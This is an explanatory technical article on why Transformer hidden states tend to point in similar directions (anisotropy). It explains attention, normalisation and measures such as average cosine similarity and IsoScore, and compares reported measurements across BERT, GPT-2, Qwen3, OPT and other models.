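# Why the hidden states of Transformer models point in similar directions: anisotropy and its candidate causes

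## What does it mean for hidden states to be anisotropic?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. The vector is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the base version of BERT and in the smallest GPT-2, two older models that appear in much of the research. Each layer revises the vector, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer. In most of the models that researchers have examined, the hidden states of even unrelated tokens, such as "violin" in one text and "mortgage" in another, point in similar directions, and in some layers they are close to parallel. An uneven spread over directions like this is called anisotropy.

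Researchers have not settled why anisotropy happens. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured it in models of text, speech and images and argued that it is inherent to the attention mechanism they share. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, identified a set of Transformers without it, the large Pythia models. Anisotropy also matters in practice because search and sentence-comparison systems often use the angle between two vectors to measure how alike two texts are, and this measure is less reliable when all vectors lean in a common direction. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, review such problems alongside newer arguments that anisotropy is compatible with good performance, or even helpful to it.

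### One token's path through a Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. Most current language models keep only its decoder, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. BERT keeps the encoder, which uses the text on both sides of a position, and is trained to fill in masked tokens.

Each token in a model's vocabulary has a learned vector called its input embedding. The model looks up this vector for each token in the input, and older designs add a second vector that marks the token's position. The result then passes through a stack of layers (12 in BERT-base). Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which works on each position separately.

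Attention runs in several parallel heads. A head takes the incoming vector $x_i$ at position $i$, multiplies it by three learned matrices and, in BERT, adds a learned constant each time:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i + b_K, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i + b_V.$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the scaled dot product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query, 64 in BERT-base. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one,

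$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},$$

and the head returns the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. One more matrix mixes the outputs of all heads back into a vector of the full width.

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, because a constant added to every score in a row cancels out. The exponential magnifies those differences, so a position whose score is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times its weight. Attention is sharp when a few positions get nearly all the weight. When the scores are close together, the head computes roughly the plain average of the values.

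The MLP computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, which widens the vector $x$, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each coordinate and narrows the result again. In the original Transformer, $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and later models mostly use smoother variants. A residual connection adds each sublayer's output to its input. The hidden state is therefore a running total, and a vector that every sublayer adds at every position can accumulate with depth.

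Layer normalisation keeps these totals in bounds. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$, $\gamma$ is a learned scale, $\beta$ is a learned shift, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The subtraction of $\mu$ looks like a remedy for anisotropy, but it isn't one. It centres the 768 numbers inside one vector. The part that makes different tokens point the same way is the mean over tokens, their common component, and most of that can pass through untouched. The shift $\beta$ even adds the same vector at every position.

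Designers place the normalisation in one of two spots. With $F$ for the sublayer, the two arrangements are

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The original Transformer and BERT are post-norm. GPT-2 and most large language models since are pre-norm, with one final normalisation after the last layer. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed why the change caught on: post-norm models start training with large gradients near the output and need a slow warm-up of the learning rate, which pre-norm models can skip. The difference also matters for anisotropy, because "the hidden state after layer 6" means rather different things in the two kinds of model. In BERT, it is the output of a normalisation, whose last step adds the shift $\beta$. In GPT-2, it is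 the unnormalised running total, and the next sublayer receives a normalised copy.

After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary item $w$ by taking the dot product $u_w \cdot h$ of the item's output embedding $u_w$ and the final hidden state $h$. A softmax over the vocabulary turns the scores into probabilities, and the training loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the token that actually came next. BERT's training applies the same kind of loss at masked positions. Many models use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, as Vaswani and colleagues did, which is called weight tying. The developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, chose separate matrices after preliminary experiments (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023).

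Older models have bias parameters, which are learned additive constants, in three kinds of place: the projections around attention, the MLP ($b_1$ and $b_2$), and the shift of each layer normalisation. Many newer models have few or none. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) names Llama and Gemma among the models that drop bias terms, and cites a report that training is steadier without them. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) adds that most open-weight language models released after 2023 have replaced layer normalisation with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting $\mu$ and usually has no shift either. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared reference code and found that Qwen2 has bias in the query, key and value projections, while Qwen3 removes it and normalises queries and keys instead. OLMo 2 normalises the output of each sublayer, which fits neither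 of the two formulas above. An explanation of anisotropy that relies on bias parameters could therefore be right for BERT but wrong for Llama.

### Cosine similarity and the random baseline

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. A set of vectors is isotropic when no direction is favoured or, in Machina and Mercer's words, when the vectors are "uniformly distributed around the origin". Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, gave the test that most later papers use. If directions are uniform, the cosine similarity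 of randomly chosen pairs averages zero, so an average well above zero is a sign of anisotropy. Ethayarajh described anisotropic vectors as all lying within a narrow cone. An average near zero does not establish isotropy, since vectors split evenly between a direction and its opposite also average about zero.

To judge how far a cosine is above zero, we can compare it with the cosine between two independent random directions in $D$ dimensions, which has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$. If we represent the directions as unit vectors $u$ and $w$ and rotate the coordinates so that $w$ lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of $u$. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is zero. The squares of $u$'s $D$ coordinates sum to one and, by symmetry, all have the same mean, so each averages $1/D$, which is therefore the variance of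 the cosine. An appendix to *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the same result coordinate by coordinate.

For $D = 768$, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036. The distribution is close to normal at that size, so about 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.11 and 0.11, or an angle between 84 and 96 degrees. In a plane, nearly a third of random pairs have a cosine above 0.6. In 768 dimensions, 0.6 is more than sixteen standard deviations above the mean, yet it is roughly the average cosine that Ethayarajh measured in the middle layers of GPT-2. The standard deviation is even smaller in wider models, at 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

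Some of a trained model's vectors should point in similar directions. Related words should lie closer together than unrelated ones, and tokens in the same sentence share a context. Attention also averages over the tokens of one input, which can make their vectors similar for reasons that don't apply across inputs. Ethayarajh therefore drew the words for the baseline from different contexts. Even these pairs of words, which have no evident relation, have vectors that are surprisingly far from orthogonal.

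The same arithmetic is behind the $\sqrt{d_k}$ in the attention score. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance $d_k$. With 64 components, the standard deviation is 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ reduces it to 1. If anisotropy gives the queries a common component and the keys one too, the components no longer average zero, and the typical score can be far from zero, whether positive or negative.

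### Embeddings, hidden states, queries and keys

Papers on anisotropy often use "embedding" or "representation" for several different objects. Five of them need separate names.

| Vector | Belongs to | Depends on context? | Length in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | a vocabulary item | no | 768 |
| Output embedding | a vocabulary item | no | 768 |
| Hidden state | a token position, after a given layer | yes | 768 |
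| Query | a token position, in one attention head | yes | 64 |
| Key | a token position, in one attention head | yes | 64 |

Evidence about one row does not by itself support a conclusion about the next. Suppose that hidden states have a common component $\bar{x}$ and feed directly into a BERT attention head. Averaging the formula for the query gives a mean query of $W_Q\bar{x} + b_Q$, as Godey and colleagues point out. A large $\bar{x}$ will often make the queries alike, but it need not, because $W_Q$ may shrink the component in that direction. Conversely, a large $b_Q$ would align the queries even if the hidden states were perfectly isotropic.

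Output embeddings can also be anisotropic without the hidden states being so, and vice versa. The training loss acts directly on the output embeddings and the final hidden state through their dot product, so it may well push on the embeddings of rare words. Godey and colleagues find it unclear why such a push should shift the hidden states in deeper layers, and anyone who argues that it does has to explain how. Ethayarajh measured a clear difference between embeddings and hidden states in ELMo, a recurrent network that predates BERT. Its input layer is close to isotropic, but the layers above it are not.

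### The candidate causes

The oldest explanation is that the training loss keeps pushing the embeddings of rare tokens in much the same direction, because those tokens are almost never the correct answer. Godey and colleagues credit this explanation to Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021). In some versions, the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes, also contributes to the shift. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, identify a cause that is present before training. They argue that in a randomly initialised network, the MLP's asymmetric nonlinearity pushes all inputs towards one arbitrary direction, and the averaging in attention strengthens this effect.

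Godey and colleagues connect anisotropy with sharp attention in two ways. Adding one fixed bias vector to all the inputs of an untrained layer sharpens its attention, so drift could help a model attend sharply. Alternatively, training may favour sharp attention and shift queries and keys to produce it, and the hidden states may shift as a result. The high cosines may instead come mostly from a few outlier dimensions, coordinates with values far larger than the rest, or from learned bias parameters such as $\beta$. Bernas and colleagues have since proposed a geometric account, in which training amplifies the few directions along which representations of language vary locally. Several of these explanations could be true together, since a network's hidden states might start out somewhat similar and become more so in training.

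The two titles from 2024 contradict each other less than they seem to, because "inherent" can mean that anisotropy is always present or that Transformers tend towards it. Godey and colleagues report exceptions themselves, including an image model called MiT, whose hidden states are close to isotropic. In an earlier version of their paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), they concluded that anisotropy affects Transformers "almost systematically". The large Pythia models show that it is not always present. They are weaker evidence against a tendency, because Machina and Mercer's own analysis is that these models optimise their final layer normalisation for isotropy, and the earlier layers could still tend towards anisotropy.

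## What does average cosine similarity measure, and what does it miss?

Most of the evidence on anisotropy comes down to one number per layer, the average cosine similarity of random pairs. The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on a corpus. Ethayarajh used sentences from the SemEval text-similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016 and kept only words that occur in at least five contexts.
2. Pick a layer and collect its hidden states.
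3. Draw random pairs of hidden states from different contexts.
4. Compute the cosine of each pair and take the mean. Repeat for every layer.

Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 words per layer. Godey and colleagues drew pairs uniformly from the whole validation set of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) drew 250,000 pairs per layer, found the same kinds of model much less anisotropic than earlier papers had, and attributed the difference to sampling noise in the smaller samples. That explanation is hard to believe, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1 and the mean of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.032. A larger gap probably comes from a different corpus or selection of tokens.

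### The average is the squared length of a mean

Let $u_i = x_i/\lVert x_i\rVert$ be the hidden states after rescaling to length 1, and let $\bar u$ be the mean of all $n$ of them. Then

$$\lVert \bar u \rVert^2 = \Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_j u_j\Big) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j u_i\cdot u_j .$$

Each $u_i \cdot u_j$ is the cosine of $x_i$ and $x_j$, so the right-hand side is the average cosine over all $n^2$ ordered pairs. These include $n$ pairs of a vector with itself, which each contribute 1. Without them, the average is

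$$\bar c = \frac{n\lVert \bar u\rVert^2 - 1}{n-1}.$$

*Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) proves that the corrected version, $\bar c$, is unbiased. If the vectors are drawn independently from a population whose mean unit vector has length $A$, then $\bar c$ has expected value $A^2$, while $\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$ overestimates $A^2$ by $(1-A^2)/n$ on average. The correction is usually tiny. For sets of 50 text embeddings in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), it lowers the average from 0.809 to 0.805.

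So average cosine similarity detects only a common component of the normalised vectors. One pass over the vectors gives their mean, $\bar u$, and therefore the exact average similarity, without sampling pairs. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) uses $\lVert\bar u\rVert$ directly, under the name used in directional statistics, the mean resultant length.

Average cosine similarity is computed from normalised vectors, so the lengths of the hidden states don't affect it. Suppose that 1% of a layer's hidden states have length 1,000 and all point in one direction, while the other 99% have length 1 and point in random directions. The mean of the raw vectors has length 10, ten times the length of a typical hidden state. The mean of the normalised vectors has length 0.01, and the average cosine is the square of that, 0.0001. This low value correctly reflects that almost no pair of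 hidden states in the layer points in similar directions, whereas the raw mean would suggest a huge drift.

### How large is the common component?

To turn a cosine into a size, write each hidden state as $x_i = c + r_i$, where the common part $c$ has length $m$ and the individual part $r_i$ has length $s$ and an independent random direction. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly orthogonal, so the dot products $c\cdot r_i$, $c \cdot r_j$ and $r_i\cdot r_j$ are all close to zero. That leaves $x_i\cdot x_j \approx m^2$ and $\lVert x_i\rVert^2 \approx m^2+s^2$, and therefore

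$$\cos(x_i,x_j)\approx\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}, \qquad \frac{m}{s}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\bar c}{1-\bar c}} .$$

When $m/s$ is 1, 3 and 10, the similarity is 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. Near the top of the scale, a small rise in similarity reflects a large change in $m/s$. From 0.90 to 0.99, the common part more than triples relative to the individual part. An average of 0.2 corresponds to a common part half as long as the individual part.

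Average cosine similarity depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $s$. It rises if $m$ grows, which is drift, but also if $s$ shrinks because a layer has contracted the differences between tokens. Several of the candidate causes differ in which of these changes they produce, so average cosine alone can't separate them.

The ratio $m/s$ also affects how to interpret one of Godey and colleagues' tests. They reasoned that if drift explains anisotropy, the length of the average hidden state, $\lVert\bar x\rVert$, should rise and fall with the average cosine across a model's layers. For several models, including GPT-2 and the speech model HuBERT, they found no significant rank correlation, and they concluded that anisotropy does not always go with drift. But by the identity above, a layer with a high average cosine always has a common component among its normalised vectors. The test uses the raw length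 $m$ instead. In a pre-norm model the running total can lengthen with depth, so $m$ may grow while $m/s$ falls. The test also has only one data point per layer. Godey and colleagues warn that it is unreliable on such small samples, and note that GPT-2's result looks different under a test for linear correlation.

### Where the average goes wrong

If points in a plane are centred on zero, with a variance of 75 along one axis and 1 along the other, they lie close to a line, half of them on each side of the origin. Two random points are about as likely to be nearly opposite as nearly parallel, so the cosines average to zero. Rudman and colleagues drew such clouds with variances of 1, 3 and 75 along the first axis, and by average cosine, all three were perfectly isotropic. By their own measure, IsoScore, the clouds use about 2.00, 1.61 and 1.03 dimensions.

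A cheap repair is to square the cosines before averaging, so that opposite vectors no longer cancel. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proves that

$$\sum_k p_k^2 = \frac{1+(n-1)\,\overline{\cos^2}}{n},$$

where $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the mean squared cosine of distinct pairs and the $p_k$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of all cosines, divided by $n$. The mean squared cosine is $1/D$ for isotropic directions in $D$ dimensions and 1 for vectors on a single line through the origin, whichever way they point along it. An average cosine near zero together with a mean squared cosine far above $1/D$ therefore indicates a stretched cloud.

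A perfectly round cloud of vectors far from the origin has an average cosine similarity close to 1, but whether it is anisotropic depends on the definition. Ethayarajh, like Machina and Mercer, treats isotropy as a property of the vectors' directions from the origin, which makes this cloud extremely anisotropic. Rudman and colleagues define a distribution as isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity. The cloud is isotropic under this definition because its location doesn't affect its covariance, so they reject average cosine similarity as a measure of isotropy.

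Their conclusion follows from their definition, but average cosine is still a suitable measure here. Cosines and attention scores both depend on where the origin is. Average cosine measures how similar the directions of unrelated hidden states are, which is what we want to explain, but it is nearly useless for determining how many directions a model uses to distinguish tokens.

Subtracting the mean needs particular care. Centred vectors $\tilde x_i$ sum to zero, so

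$$0 = \Big\lVert\sum_i \tilde x_i\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i\lVert\tilde x_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde x_j .$$

If $n$ centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is always $-1/(n-1)$, however they are arranged. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) points this out and withdraws evidence from an earlier report by the same authors, which had treated such a value as a sign of learned structure. An average cosine near zero after centring therefore does not prove that the centred vectors are isotropic.

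When vector lengths are very unequal, centring can raise the average cosine. In the example where 1% of the vectors are long, the raw mean has length 10. Subtracting it from the short vectors leaves nearly all of them pointing in the direction opposite to the mean, and the average cosine rises from 0.0001 to about 0.95.

### The alternatives

The closest relative of average cosine is the ratio of the mean's length to the average length,

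$$\mathrm{MNR} = \frac{\lVert\frac1n\sum_i x_i\rVert}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert}.$$

If all vectors have the same length, this ratio equals $\lVert\bar u\rVert$, and its square is the average cosine. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, report the range of both measures across the layers of three code models. For CodeLlama, the squared ratio runs from 0.72 to 0.98 and the average cosine from 0.74 to 0.97. The ends of the ranges also agree to within 0.02 for the other two models, so unequal lengths had little effect there. They have a large effect in the example with 1% of long vectors, where the ratio is 0.91.

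An older measure, which Arora and colleagues' work on word vectors inspired, uses a partition function,

$$Z(a)=\sum_i e^{a\cdot x_i}, \qquad I=\frac{\min_a Z(a)}{\max_a Z(a)},$$

where $a$ ranges over unit vectors. A score of 1 means that no direction is favoured. Nobody can search all unit vectors, so in practice $a$ ranges over the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are the vectors. For short vectors, $Z(a)\approx n(1+a\cdot\bar x)$ plus smaller terms, so the mean has the first say in the score. The exponential also makes the score depend on scale, and doubling every vector changes it. The approximation adds a problem of its own: when Rudman and colleagues rotated a point cloud, which leaves its shape alone, the score moved from 0.45 to 0.67.

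Biś and colleagues used this score when they reported that subtracting the mean makes hidden states almost isotropic. Rudman and colleagues object that the score is close to 1 for any data with zero mean. This is slightly overstated, because the score fell in their own tests when one direction of a centred cloud had much larger variance than the others. Still, a high score after centring is weak evidence about the cloud's shape.

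Other measures start from the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances along the data's principal axes. With $p_k=\lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$, two common ways to count the directions in use are

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad \text{participation ratio}=\frac{(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

Both equal $D$ when all the variances are the same and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. Computing a covariance removes the mean, so a common component affects neither.

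"Effective rank" has more than one meaning. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) computes it from the singular values of the uncentred matrix instead of the eigenvalues of a covariance. For example, a cloud in 768 dimensions with a round individual part and $m/s=3$ has an average cosine of 0.90. With a very large sample, its effective rank is 768 from the covariance, about 2.7 from the eigenvalues of the uncentred second-moment matrix, and about 550 from the singular values. Readers can therefore learn very little about a common component from an effective rank unless the paper states how it was computed.

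In the output embeddings of 108 small language models, Kulkarni and colleagues found that low effective rank usually went with high average cosine similarity, but some models had both a high rank and a high cosine. A single shared direction may explain part of this pattern, since it can raise the average cosine while barely lowering an effective rank computed from singular values.

IsoScore turns the same eigenvalues into a score between 0 and 1. It rescales them to a vector $\hat\lambda=\sqrt D\,\lambda/\lVert\lambda\rVert$ and measures the distance to $\mathbf 1=(1,\dots,1)$, the result for an isotropic cloud:

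$$\delta=\frac{\lVert\hat\lambda-\mathbf 1\rVert}{\sqrt{2(D-\sqrt D)}} .$$

Two further rescalings convert this defect into a share of dimensions in use. The construction looks elaborate, but $\hat\lambda$ and $\mathbf 1$ both have squared length $D$, so the distance depends only on the sum of $\hat\lambda$. Bernas and colleagues show that everything then collapses to

$$\mathrm{IsoScore}=\frac{\text{participation ratio}-1}{D-1}.$$

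A cloud with equal variance along $k$ of its $D$ dimensions and none along the rest has an IsoScore of $(k-1)/(D-1)$. Two clouds with the same variances along different axes get the same score, so IsoScore measures how uneven the spread is but doesn't identify which directions are responsible.

IsoScore underestimates isotropy when the sample is small. With as many vectors as dimensions, even perfectly isotropic data score only about one half, because the sample covariance is uneven by chance. To correct this, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, introduced IsoScore\*, which applies the same formula to a blend of the sample covariance $\Sigma_X$ and a covariance $\Sigma_S$ from a much larger sample, $(1-\zeta)\Sigma_X+\zeta\Sigma_S$. They tested it on a 768-dimensional distribution with a true score of 0.86. IsoScore\* was stable with as few as 700 points, a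 sample size at which plain IsoScore scored well below the true value.

| Measure | Value for isotropic data | Does subtracting the mean change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | yes |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0 | yes, to exactly 0 |
| Partition-function score | 1 | yes |
| Effective rank, from the covariance | $D$ | no |
| Effective rank, from the uncentred matrix | $D$ | yes |
| IsoScore and IsoScore\* | 1 | no |

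Average cosine similarity depends on the mean of the hidden states, while IsoScore measures only how they spread around it, so the two can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Ethayarajh found that anisotropy generally increases with depth. Rudman and colleagues found low IsoScores throughout the models they examined, with no significant decline from the earlier layers to the later ones. These findings are compatible if the mean grows with depth while the shape of the spread around it stays much the same. When Rudman and Eickhoff trained models with a penalty on average cosine similarity, the mean of the hidden states changed but IsoScore\* did not. Outlier dimensions can affect either kind of measure, since a coordinate with a large constant value raises average cosine similarity and one with a large variance lowers IsoScore.

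### Choices that change the number

Tokens of the same text share more than tokens of different texts. To allow for this, add a part of length $t$ that belongs to the sequence, so that a hidden state is the sum of a common, a sequence and an individual part. The expected similarities become

$$\text{between sequences: }\frac{m^2}{m^2+t^2+s^2},\qquad \text{within a sequence: }\frac{m^2+t^2}{m^2+t^2+s^2}.$$

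A component common to all hidden states raises the average cosine similarity both between texts and within a text. Attention averaging within a text may raise only the within-text similarity, so pairs drawn from a single text can't be used to distinguish rank collapse from anisotropy. When pairs are sampled uniformly from $N$ texts of equal length, about one pair in $N$ has both hidden states from the same text, which is negligible for a large corpus but not for a batch of 16.

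Ethayarajh measured similarity within sentences separately, but subtracted a random-pair baseline that is not directly comparable. The within-sentence measure is the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean vector of its sentence. For vectors of equal length, this equals $\lVert\bar u\rVert$, the length of the mean of the sentence's unit vectors, whereas the baseline is a squared length. If random pairs average 0.36 and being in the same sentence has no effect on similarity, a 20-word sentence still scores about $\sqrt{0.36+0.64/20}\approx0.63$, which is 0.27 above the baseline. Ethayarajh's finding that words in the same sentence are more alike than random words in every layer of BERT therefore needs to be checked by comparing pairs within sentences with random pairs.

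In decoder models, the first token of a text can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same special token, the hidden state at that position is identical in every text. In many models, it also has a much larger norm than the other hidden states. In texts of 512 tokens, only about 0.4% of random pairs involve a first token, so including them can't change the average cosine by more than 0.01. In sentences of ten tokens, the share is 19%. But even in the 512-token texts, a single vector with a very large norm can dominate the raw mean, the mean-norm ratio and the covariance.

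Pooling, which replaces a text's hidden states with their average, pushes similarity up. If the individual parts of $T$ tokens are independent, averaging shrinks their length from $s$ to $s/\sqrt T$, and the similarity between texts becomes

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+t^2+s^2/T}.$$

With $m=s$ and no sequence part, the similarity is 0.50 for single tokens, 0.91 after pooling ten and 0.99 after pooling a hundred. Real tokens in a text are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but pooled values such as those of Diera and colleagues are still not comparable with token-level ones. Pooling also makes text length a confounder. Solutions to the same programming problems averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. At some layers of one of the three models, the similarity between a programming language and English problem descriptions correlated with code length, with a rank correlation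 of up to 0.96 in absolute value. Diera and colleagues therefore restricted their comparisons to programs of 200 to 800 characters.

The average also depends on which vectors are included. Averaging over an embedding matrix gives every vocabulary item equal weight, while averaging over the hidden states of running text weights items by how often they occur. In the corpus that Bernas and colleagues used, "the" makes up 4.6% of the tokens and "generator" about two in a million. A cluster of rare-token embeddings can therefore dominate the first average and have no noticeable effect on the second. Kulkarni and colleagues measured only the final hidden state of the last token in each sequence. They found low cosine similarity even in models with strongly aligned output embeddings, and they advise against using the two measurements interchangeably.

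The random baseline depends on a model's width $D$, since the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt D$. Godey and colleagues suggest that future measures of isotropy account for this in wide models such as Llama-65B, which has 8,192 dimensions.

That standard deviation is for a single pair, and an average over many pairs varies much less. In 768 dimensions, an average cosine of 0.01 over 1,000 independent pairs is almost nine standard errors above zero, even though the common part of the vectors is only a tenth as long as the individual part. The ratio $m/s$ is more useful than the distance from the baseline for comparing models of different widths, because the same ratio gives about the same average cosine in any high dimension.

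## Which models are anisotropic, and which are not?

In 2019, Ethayarajh measured the anisotropy of each layer in BERT-base, the smallest GPT-2 and ELMo. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words is roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbs steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. Similarity generally rises with depth in BERT and ELMo too, though BERT's second-to-last layer is much more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a fixed vector for each word from its characters, is nearly isotropic. Ethayarajh concluded that high anisotropy is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

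ELMo is anisotropic but has no self-attention, so self-attention can't be necessary for anisotropy. Context-dependent vectors aren't necessary either. Ethayarajh cites an earlier finding by Mimno and Thompson that skip-gram vectors are not isotropic, and skip-gram gives each word a single vector whatever its context.

### Recent measurements of language models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five model families are multilingual (BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3). The fifth, OPT, is a baseline trained mostly on English text. They ran every model on the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages, sampled 10,000 tokens per language, and averaged the cosine similarity between hidden states over 5,000 random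 token pairs at each layer. About nine in ten pairs combine tokens from different languages. Even so, they report an average above 0.85 at mid-depth for every model, and 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. The lowest peak is 0.86, in BLOOM-560M. XGLM-4.5B is a partial exception, since its average dips to 0.57 partway through the network.

They also counted how many principal directions it takes to cover 98% of the variance around the mean. For six of the models, at the layer where the languages overlap most, the two measurements are:

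| Model | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of variance | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 1,024 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 4,096 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same high average cosine, but their hidden states are spread differently. OPT's tokens vary around their mean in most of the available directions, while two directions cover nearly all the variance in Qwen3. (Two is the smallest number the procedure allows, so one might be enough.) A few tokens with enormous norms could produce the Qwen3 pattern by themselves, but they could not produce the high average cosine. The high average may therefore have different causes in different model families.

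GPT-2 is most anisotropic in its last layer. In the later models BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, anisotropy rises quickly after the input, stays roughly level for many layers and falls sharply in the last two. Part of this fall may come from the final normalisation, since common software returns the last hidden state only after that step, and its learned scale can shrink the coordinates that hold the common component. But GPT-2 also has a final normalisation, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

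Some recent measurements are lower. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last hidden states of different prompts and reports average similarities of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, with little change from layer to layer. The average for a Pythia model is about 0.8. This comparison leaves out the last layer, so it doesn't contradict the near-isotropy that Machina and Mercer found in the large Pythia models' final output. For unrelated questions, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports high averages in all the models it covers, and above 0.90 in several from the Qwen family.

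The code models that Diera and colleagues measured look more anisotropic than Llama. Qwen2.5-Coder ranges from 0.84 to 0.95 across its layers, and StarEncoder, a small encoder, from 0.94 to 0.98. CodeLlama never falls below 0.74. However, these values are pooled, and pooling alone can produce a gap this large. If single tokens have an average similarity of 0.2, pooling ten independent tokens raises it to 0.71.

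### The input embeddings of six models

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, extended the comparison to six recent models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3-Base with 671 billion. The figures below describe the models' input embedding tables, not their hidden states. The last column estimates the length of a typical embedding by dividing the length of the mean embedding by the square root of the average cosine. This assumes that all embeddings in a table have the same length.

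| Model | Length of the mean embedding | Average cosine | Implied length of one embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | about 100 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

The average cosine between GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings is 0.05, which doesn't support Shravan's claim that the model is an outlier, about 60 times as anisotropic as any other in the set except SmolLM2. Shravan measured anisotropy by the length of the mean embedding, which is long in this model because its embeddings are long. It is only about a quarter as long as what remains of a typical embedding after the mean is subtracted.

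The embeddings of Qwen3-32B are close to isotropic, with an average cosine of 0.02, while Holmström and colleagues found average cosines of 0.99 or more for hidden states in smaller Qwen3 models. Unless the 32B model differs greatly from the smaller ones, most of the alignment must arise in the layers after the embedding. However, the embedding average counts every vocabulary item equally, so the embeddings of common tokens could have an average cosine above 0.02.

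DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B have the lowest averages in the table, 0.01 and 0.02, and keep separate input and output embeddings. SmolLM2, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 tie the two matrices and have higher averages. We would expect this pattern if the training loss aligned the output embeddings and tying passed that alignment on to the input embeddings. But the tied models here are also far smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence.

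### Bidirectional attention in Llama

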